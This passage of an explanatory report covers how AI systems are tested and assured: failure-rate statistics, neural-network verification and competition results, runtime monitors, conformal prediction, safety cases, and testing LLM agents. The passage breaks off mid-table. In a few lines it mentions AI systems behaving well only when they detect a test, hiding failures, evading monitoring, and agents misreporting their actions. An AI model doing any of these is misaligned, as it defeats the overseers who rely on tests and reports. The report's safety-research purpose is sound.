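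Testers can also search for failures, adjusting the weather, the traffic or the pixels of an image until the system fails. This is often the quickest way to find faults worth fixing. But finding 50 failures this way doesn't show how often the system fails in use, because the testers were looking for bad cases. And if a search finds nothing, developers can be reassured only if they assume it could have reached the dangerous cases.

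Testers can use importance sampling to estimate the real failure rate from a deliberately harsh test. They make dangerous situations more common than in reality, then give each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on 1 trip in 10,000, and a car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those cases and never fails otherwise. Its true failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million trips, so 10,000 ordinary trips would probably show no failures.

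Now let the pedestrian appear in half of 10,000 simulated trips. The car faces 5,000 pedestrians and hits about 50. The simulator has made the situation 5,000 times too common (0.5 ÷ 0.0001), so each failure counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure:

estimated rate = 50 × (1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 10,000 = one in a million.

An estimate from just 10,000 trips would typically be within about 14% of the true failure rate. But it relies on the testers knowing how often pedestrians step out. If pedestrians actually step out on 1 trip in 1,000, the true failure rate is 10 times the estimate.

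The testers also have to know which trips are dangerous. Suppose the car has another fault that causes a crash on one in 100,000 ordinary trips. The simulation's 5,000 ordinary trips would include no such crash 95% of the time, and the true failure rate would then be 11 times the estimate.

Prior evidence can also reduce the number of trials needed. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, a prior belief works like extra hours of failure-free testing. If an agency wants a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure and can test for only 1,000, its prior belief has to be worth the other 999,000. Almost all of its confidence then comes from earlier evidence, perhaps from an older version or another city, that it has to assume applies to this system.

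### One version in one set of conditions

Results from any of these methods hold only for the version tested and the conditions sampled. Strigini points out, in a message quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that RAND's calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Distribution shift violates the assumption about use. For instance, Waymo's comparison provides no evidence about the safety of Waymo's cars on freeways, however many miles they drive on city streets.

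Evidence from earlier testing may not hold after an update, because a fix or a round of retraining can introduce new faults. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to regain confidence after a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by that fix. Discarding all the earlier evidence after every update would be too strict, because successive versions usually have a lot in common. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, so engineers have to guess how much of that evidence to keep.

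Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a new version of its software would have to drive for about 16 months without a death to meet RAND's lowest figure using only its own miles. Waymo would probably have replaced that version by then.

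## What can be proved about a neural network?

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite. For a neural network f, the task is usually to show that

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a safe set Y.

For a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, the input set X might be every position and speed of another aircraft that is close and directly ahead, and the set of allowed outputs Y might be every output except "clear of conflict". A proof covers every input in X, including rare ones, so it can rule out failures that might take millions of years to appear in operation. But people have to choose X and Y, and the proof does not extend beyond them.

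### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of numbers from the previous layer and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that f is at most 1.5.

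The simplest method pushes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, so their sum is at most 2. Because this bound is above 1.5, the proof fails, but the method has not found a violation either. The bound is loose because the ranges don't record that the two ReLUs can't both output 1 at the same time. The first outputs 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

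Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0, so f = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, f = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A solver-based tool reaches the same result by searching for a counterexample. It lists the constraints that a counterexample must satisfy, here that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that f is greater than 1.5. The first case requires x₁ − x₂ > 1.5, which is impossible, and the second case fails in the same way. Ruling out every case proves the property. Any numbers that satisfied all the constraints would be an input that breaks it.

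Bound propagation is the general name for the method that failed above, and better versions of it use sloping lines instead of fixed ranges. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1) ÷ 2. Applying this to both units gives

f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) ÷ 2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1) ÷ 2 = 1,

because the inputs cancel out. This proves the property without any splitting. However, the line overestimates each unit's output by up to 0.5, and in a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer.

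Branch-and-bound therefore combines bounds with splitting. The tool computes bounds and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it picks one ReLU and splits the problem in two, assuming in one half that the unit is on (its input is positive) and in the other that it is off. Each half has tighter bounds, and the tool keeps splitting any half that remains unproven.

The number of splits determines how much computation the check takes. A ReLU is undecided if some inputs in X turn it on and others turn it off. Once a tool has fixed every undecided unit as on or off, the network is a linear function and is easy to check. But n undecided units give 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Good bounds can eliminate huge numbers of cases together, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. In practice, every known method can take exponentially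 longer on the worst cases as networks grow.

### Reluplex and collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Developers of a prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but tests could not rule out bad advice at some point between those tested.

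Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), five outputs, and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Katz and colleagues wrote a solver, Reluplex, that postpones splitting. It lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent temporarily, repairs the mismatch, and splits on that ReLU only after repairing it several times. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

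The team ran 171 checks of ten properties, testing some properties on a single network and others on nearly all of them. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. For example, it proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. One counterexample confirmed an error that had appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to fix the error by retraining.

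The other 35 counterexamples all concerned one property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated action when the intruder is far away and much slower. The team later considered this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification.

Reluplex was slow, taking 110 hours of computing to check one property across 41 networks, or about 2.7 hours per network. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems in a standard ACAS Xu set, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

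### The 2026 verification competition

Those three tools took part in VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on the same problems, using machines of equal cost. It has grown quickly. In 2025, the regular track had eight teams and 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A year later, there were 13 tools and 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

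The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with sloping lines and branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Its results show that the problem sets varied in difficulty.

| Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
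| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predicting power flows in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying images with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers chose the problems themselves, sometimes removing those that were too easy, and almost a third come from the tiny sentence classifiers, so the 94% does not measure how much of the general problem they have solved. For traffic signs, every solved problem was one where the network failed.

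The table also shows that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, but only 62% of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, multiplies computed values together and uses other operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their developers had simplified them to make verification feasible. Difficulty also depends on how much the input is allowed to change, because a small enough change leaves most ReLUs decided.

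Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of them, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. A network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and proofs were possible for 35.5%.

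Verification tools themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that reports counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The winner did so once, on a set of problems that its developers had designed to catch false proofs.

There may be more errors that nobody noticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool Act reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than the winner's 123. That set is poor at exposing false proofs because its designers removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so Act's result could be a breakthrough or could include false proofs. Act also made 10 errors on other sets.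 Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network that only just satisfies a property in theory may violate it on a particular machine. The organisers check every counterexample with one fixed version of one program. They acknowledge that this makes the results repeatable but doesn't establish what would happen in other setups. Developers can guard against rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

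### Randomised smoothing

Exact proofs take a lot of computation because the tool has to analyse individual units. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works on much larger networks, but the guarantee is only probabilistic. The user adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original classifier.

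Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier answers "stop sign" for a share p of all possible noisy copies. An attacker now changes the image by a total distance r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The noisy copies of the old and new images overlap, so the share of "stop sign" answers cannot fall very far. In the worst case it falls to

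Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r ÷ σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Stop sign" therefore keeps its majority as long as

r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The user has to estimate p by sampling, using the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests. If 1,000 noisy copies all produce the answer "stop sign", p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 gives a guaranteed distance of 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37. The guarantee can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative, though a larger sample makes this less likely.

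A distance of 1.37 is also small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image, it changes each by about 0.0035, less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. Doubling the distance with the same noise would require the classifier to give the same answer on about 160 million noisy copies. Adding more noise takes less computation but makes the image harder to recognise. The system also has to run the classifier many times for every decision, which may be too slow for a moving car.

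Some tools in VNN-COMP offer a different probabilistic method, conformal prediction, which uses a sample of outputs to estimate a range that will probably contain other outputs. It too gives a weaker guarantee but lets users check larger networks.

### Robustness to pixel changes is a narrow property

Faster tools would not solve the problem of specification. Many of the competition's vision problems ask whether a network's answer stays the same when the pixels of one particular photograph change slightly. If the photograph shows a pedestrian, a proof means that slight changes will not make the network miss the pedestrian in that photograph. It does not cover the same pedestrian one step to the left, because even a small movement can change many pixels by a large amount. **A network that answered "road clear" to every image would be perfectly robust.**

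Properties closer to real conditions can still be very narrow. One set of 100 properties in the competition concerns a robot's camera that moves or turns slightly. The winning tool proved 93 of these properties, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Making X wider can cause the opposite problem. The designers turned each chatbot sentence and its rewordings into lists of numbers and drew a box around each group. The network had to classify every point in a box correctly, and it failed for 61% of the boxes. Some of those failures may be at points that don't correspond to any sentence a person could write.

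Another approach is to use a second network, called a generator, to represent the images. In one example, the generator produces the view from an aircraft on a taxiway, given the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A tool can then check a property for every position in a range, which is much closer to what an engineer wants to know. But the result applies to the real aircraft only if the generator can produce every image the camera might capture, and the proof does not establish that.

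ACAS Xu is easier to specify because its inputs are measured quantities such as distance and speed. But the properties concern only the system's advice, and whether the aircraft collide also depends on how both move afterwards. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice would keep the aircraft apart.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving properties of what happens in the world as well as of a network's outputs. The 17 authors of this position paper include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. Dalrymple was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme funded work on the idea. The proposal has three parts:

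- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The task from the start of this section is then to show that, for every situation in X, every outcome the world model allows after the system acts is in Y. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of a bad outcome.

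Suppose a car travels at up to 20 metres per second and brakes whenever an obstacle is within 60 metres. The world model assumes that the brakes slow the car by at least 4 metres per second every second. The specification forbids hitting a stationary obstacle that first appears at least 60 metres away. The stopping distance is at most 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres, so the verifier can prove that the car stops in time. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second. At top speed, the car would then need 200 metres to stop and would hit an obstacle 60 metres away, even though the proof is correct under the world model's assumption.

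Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems. Testers may miss a rare or deliberately hidden failure, and a system could behave well only when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using explicit models, although bridge builders achieved this improvement without proving that a bridge was safe in every possible condition.

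The real world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof will meet its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is a reasonable way to state the uncertainty, but a strong guarantee would require a very accurate model. A controller that acts 10 times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for an hour is only 96.5%. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The real risk could be much lower, because not every error in the model would cause an accident, but nobody could confirm such a small ε by testing.

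They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate models must be possible. Even if so, people might not be able to inspect and trust such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They propose describing a set of things that people might do and requiring safety for all of them. However, no car can meet that requirement if the set includes a pedestrian who jumps in front of a moving car, and if the set omits this case, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

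Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer who reads the braking assumption can ask whether it holds on ice. But a winter road test might reveal the problem even if nobody had thought to ask.

**The specification.** Engineers already write specifications for medical device software and for robots that must avoid collisions. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it is much harder to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

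Suggested approaches include using simpler substitutes for harm, combining several specifications, and having neural networks represent concepts that are hard to define. The last approach weakens the guarantee considerably. If a neural network decides what counts as a pedestrian, the proof depends on a network with the same weaknesses as the one it was meant to check.

VNN-COMP results suggest that nobody will soon prove much about a large language model directly. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for weaker guarantees, such as limits on probability, and expect AI to make theorem proving easier. They also point out that verifying a system's output instead of the system can be enough.

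Max Tegmark, a co-author, develops this last idea in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He suggests that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful neural networks directly. A network could instead write an ordinary program, which people would verify and then use. In Tegmark's example, if Bengio invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the code rather than steer the rocket himself. Tegmark says that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation are building open-source tools for this and verifying the messaging app Signal.

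AI systems that write proofs could make this practical because nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof. A small conventional program can check each step and reject the proof if any step is wrong. People still have to read the statement that the system proved to make sure it describes the property they need.

Two researchers used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build the verifier Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results. This shows that AI can help to write a competitive verifier, but users still have to trust the verifier's code unless it produces proofs that they can check separately.

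Verified programs are promising for tasks that people know how to specify, such as encrypting a message or calculating a benefit payment. They help much less with recognising a pedestrian, because nobody can write down the rules for that. Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to be able to monitor the world model's assumptions while the system is running, since a proof that assumes good braking no longer applies once the road freezes.

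## How can a system be made safe when its learned component cannot be verified?

Engineers can sometimes use a learned component that they can't verify, as long as the rest of the system catches its mistakes. They then need to verify only the parts that catch those mistakes, which can be much simpler than the learned component. But those parts also rely on assumptions, and someone still has to make the case that the whole system is safe enough.

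### A monitor and a fallback

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor watches a learned component in operation and switches to a safe fallback when needed. The classic design, Simplex, has four elements:

- An unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system.
- A fallback controller is simple enough to verify.
- A monitor repeatedly checks the state of the system.
- A switching rule determines when the fallback takes over and when the network gets control back.

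*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the network does. For example, a car's fallback might only be able to stop the car.

The switching rule has to act while the fallback can still recover. The car in the previous section needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the monitor runs 10 times a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, and if the brakes take half a second to respond, it travels another 10. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback when an obstacle is 62 metres away. At 55 metres nothing has gone wrong yet, but the fallback can no longer guarantee that the car will stop in time.

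Engineers calculate in advance the set of states from which the fallback can recover. If the set is too large, the monitor will switch too late, and if it is too small, the monitor will keep interrupting the network unnecessarily. Some designs avoid abrupt switches by blending the two controllers' commands, or by making the smallest change that keeps the network's command safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) reports that blends are hard to prove safe and that the smallest-change method can make the controls chatter near the limit.

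*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a blending system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Its fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The software predicted the path the aircraft would take if it began that turn immediately, and gave the fallback more control as the path came closer to a limit. In 14 tests, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and position limits but exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the software used a simplified model of the aircraft's controls. A human was flying, so the tests provide no direct evidence about a learned controller, although the same software could supervise one.

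*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) tests a learned controller, a neural network that drives a simulated car. A safety layer finds obstacles with a laser sensor and a conventional program, and brakes if the network has missed one. An older version of the layer brakes for anything nearby. The new version also uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are, so it can release the throttle instead of braking when an obstacle is in the next lane. Each setup was run 10 times.

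| Obstacle missed by the network | Network alone | Older safety layer | New safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| In the next lane: runs completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

The network collided in all 10 runs because the researchers made it miss the obstacle, so these runs don't measure how often it would crash by itself. Ten runs without a collision are also weak evidence, since they only support a failure probability below 26%. The better evidence is a proof that the laser program detects every obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. But the proof assumes that the sensors work and the obstacles are stationary, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road, as in the 2018 Uber crash.

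The last row shows that a safety layer can be too cautious. With the older layer, the car stopped for a harmless obstacle in nine of 10 runs. The new layer did much better, but its completed runs still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. Stopping can also defeat the purpose of a journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most monitors for cars check for local dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

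The monitor also has to keep working if the network's software crashes or an attacker takes it over. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a rover's neural network and its safety functions on one chip but in separate virtual machines. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near walls, and the rover finished the course. But they chose the speed limits by experiment, so they had tested this fallback, not verified it.

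### Abstaining when uncertain

A monitor can measure the distance to an obstacle, but it cannot directly measure whether a claim is fraudulent. A classifier can instead report its confidence and abstain when confidence is low, leaving the decision to a person or another system.

Letting a program act without review when it is confident works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. If a benefits agency lets a calibrated program clear claims at 99% confidence, it can expect about 100 errors in 10,000 such claims. If only 95% of those answers are right, there will be about 500. Developers can measure calibration on held-out cases and correct it. But a calibrated program isn't necessarily useful. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a program that gave every claim a 1% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't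 help the agency distinguish fraudulent claims from valid ones.

Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to locate the corners of a runway and estimate the likely error for each corner. They warn that such a network can be confidently and badly wrong on images unlike its training data, so they added a geometric check. Software calculates the aircraft position that best fits the four predicted corners, then rejects the network's output if the fit is much worse than the estimated errors would allow.

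In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible position of the aircraft fitted all four corners, so the check could reject the output. When the researchers simulated the same error across their test images, the faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. But if all the corners are wrong in a consistent way, they may fit a false position perfectly and pass the check. When the check does reject an output, the pilot or another system still needs a different way to find the runway.

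Conformal prediction provides a guarantee even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. The agency takes 999 past claims with known answers that the developers did not use in training, and scores how badly the model's output fits the right answer for each. It uses the 950th lowest score as a threshold. For a new claim, the program keeps every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. This may leave "fraud", "honest", both or occasionally neither, and the program abstains unless exactly one answer is left.

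If the new claim comes from the same population as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The probability that the returned answers include the true one is therefore at least 950 in 1,000, or 95%. This guarantee has three limitations.

- It covers all claims together, not the ones the program decides alone. Suppose 500 claims in 1,000 return both answers, which can't be wrong. All 50 permitted errors could then fall among the other 500, giving an error rate of 10%.
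- It is an average over fraudulent and honest claims. With fraud at 1%, the program could leave out "fraud" for every fraudulent claim and still be right 99% of the time. The agency can set a separate threshold for each type of claim, if it has enough known frauds.
- It no longer holds after a distribution shift, such as the arrival of a new kind of fraud.

### Two channels and their shared failures

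Designers can also use two components, or channels, so that one works when the other fails. Suppose each channel fails once in a thousand demands, or occasions when the system has to act. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on one in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the other, such as fog. The joint failure rate is

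0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 20,000. That is about 50 times worse, and almost all of it comes from the shared failures. A third channel that also fails in fog would barely help. Reducing the shared part from 5% to 1% would cut the rate to about one in 90,000.

A second copy of the same network would make the same mistakes, so the channels need different designs. *GURU* (2026) describes using different designs as the established defence in nuclear plants. Knight and Leveson found that different designs can still fail together, so designers also try to use different sensors and methods.

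Bansal and colleagues concluded that their safety layer could use the learned driver's lane estimates, because the obstacle detector doesn't depend on them. They ruled out any processing step that feeds the detector, because a single fault there could cause both the detector and the layer that checks it to miss an obstacle. Their guarantee also excludes cases where the lane estimates are wrong.

Engineers can test the pair together instead of assuming that the two fail independently. Supporting a joint failure rate of one in 20,000 demands takes about 60,000 demands without a joint failure.

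### Checking every input with a safety net

If the possible inputs are few enough, engineers can check all of them and correct the network's mistakes individually. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems related to ACAS Xu. As in the ACAS Xu prototype, the networks compressed a table of correct advice for a grid of situations. The team compared each network with the table at every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In use, the system checks the stored corrections first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

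| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Memory for networks and store | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The result agrees with the table at every grid point, however bad the network is, because a worse network only needs a larger store. But real aircraft fly between grid points. The system then uses the nearest grid point, and the check doesn't show that the resulting advice is right for the aircraft's actual situation. An earlier version of the method covered continuous regions but checked a much coarser division of a smaller problem.

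The savings in memory are also doubtful. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with a table of at least 4 GiB for the full collision-avoidance system. A table with one byte of advice for each point on their own grids would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than the safety nets take. The method might still save memory on the real systems, which they estimate would need up to 1.2 billion points per network, but nobody has shown that it does. It does not work for camera images, because there are far too many possible images to list and no table of right answers.

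### Assurance cases

A proof about a laser detector and a calibration test on runway images each support only part of the conclusion that a system is safe. An assurance case brings such evidence together with a claim and an argument for why the evidence supports it. It divides large claims into smaller ones until each has evidence that a reviewer can inspect.

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for learned components. It has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the safety argument. A simplified safety case for the pedestrian detector in a slow hospital shuttle might include the following.

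| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is tolerable | A separate laser-triggered brake catches most of the misses | Hazard analysis and brake tests, including in fog |
| The data cover the shuttle's operational domain | Every condition on the route appears often enough | Counts of images by light, weather and type of pedestrian |
| The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 | A worse detector would be unlikely to pass the test | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, from recordings the developers never saw |
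| It works as well in the shuttle as in the test | The camera, software and conditions are the same | Trials on the route and a log of misses in use |

This layout helps a reviewer find weak points. For example, if only 12 of the 3,000 encounters involved wheelchair users, the test shows only that the system's miss rate for them is below about 22%, which is a serious gap at a hospital.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and its interaction with people. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the case has to address, but doesn't set a pass mark or a number of test miles. It also calls for measurements in operation that would reveal a false claim in the case, and requires assessment by people independent of the development team.

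Critics object that engineers who write a safety case start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011 and recommended that they try to show that the system is unsafe instead. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. The safety case missed the danger that caused the fire, and BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

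Anyone who independently challenges a safety case needs enough time and access to find problems, and the authority to stop approval. Independence alone was not enough on the Nimrod project, which had an independent adviser from another company, QinetiQ. The review found that QinetiQ too had failed to do its job properly.

Another reply is that authors should record every doubt about a safety case, along with what resolved it or why they accepted it. This would make one-sided arguments easier to spot, but the open hazards on the Nimrod were a kind of recorded doubt, and the project went ahead anyway. Recording doubts helps only if somebody has to resolve them before the system enters service. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who know the system write them, and call them "risk cases".

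AI developers have begun to propose similar cases for their most advanced models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls for a safety case before the company releases a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities. The simplest safety case uses tests of a model's abilities to argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, but this argument fails once the model becomes capable enough. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) explores alternatives, including the argument that monitoring and other controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. This approach resembles runtime assurance, except that the monitor is often another unverified language model, which may share the first model's blind spots.

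## How are general-purpose models and agents tested for a particular use?

A public agency that wants a large language model usually adapts a general-purpose one, which another company trained for many tasks and sells access to, rather than building its own. A benefits agency, for example, might use one to run an assistant that answers claimants' questions and drafts letters. The agency has to decide whether the assistant is fit for this work, which the model's developer may never have considered.

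### What a buyer can't specify or inspect

The fraud detector in the first section had one kind of input and two possible outputs. Claimants can ask the assistant anything, and a question can have many acceptable answers. If a claimant asks whether her payment will stop when her daughter moves back in, a good reply might explain the rule, ask about the daughter's income or pass the question to a caseworker. The agency can state some requirements, such as never disclosing another claimant's details, but it can't write a complete specification of a good reply.

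The agency also can't look inside the model. It usually sends text to the provider's computers through an API, an interface between programs, and gets text back. This is enough for many tests, and NIST used API access to test the applications in its pilot. But without the training data, the agency can't check whether the model was trained on the test questions, and without the parameters, it can't use most of the proof methods described earlier.

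The provider may also replace the model with a new version, which makes earlier test results out of date, as retraining does. The agency can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and it can keep its own test cases to rerun after each change. It should also rerun them when it edits the assistant's standing instructions or the documents the assistant uses, because those edits can change the answers.

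Agents are even harder to test. An agent is a system in which a model acts through tools, such as a search of claim records or a form that changes a payment. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of tasks without a mistake, assuming that mistakes are independent. Testers also need to inspect the records afterwards, because an agent can report that it has updated an address when it has changed the wrong one.

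NIST writes in its outline for a TEVV standard that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable", mainly because of their complexity. Engineers can't easily divide a large model into parts to check separately, and its unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to tell how it will affect software built on it. The training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. NIST also points out that people can't make some objectives precise enough to verify. That problem would remain even if the tools in VNN-COMP could handle the largest models.

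The agency can still verify the ordinary code around the model. For example, the payment form could reject any change above a set amount unless a caseworker has approved it. Engineers can prove that this rule holds whatever the model does, but the proof would not show that smaller changes are correct.

### NIST's guidance on planning and running tests

Most of the evidence about the assistant therefore has to come from tests. NIST has been writing guidance on how to design these tests, and most of that guidance is still in draft.

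The broadest approach is the TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2), which NIST describes as a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the stages. The example below is invented for the benefits agency, though NIST's draft also includes a worked example.

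| Stage | What the agency might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Decide that the assistant should shorten waiting times without giving wrong advice about entitlement |
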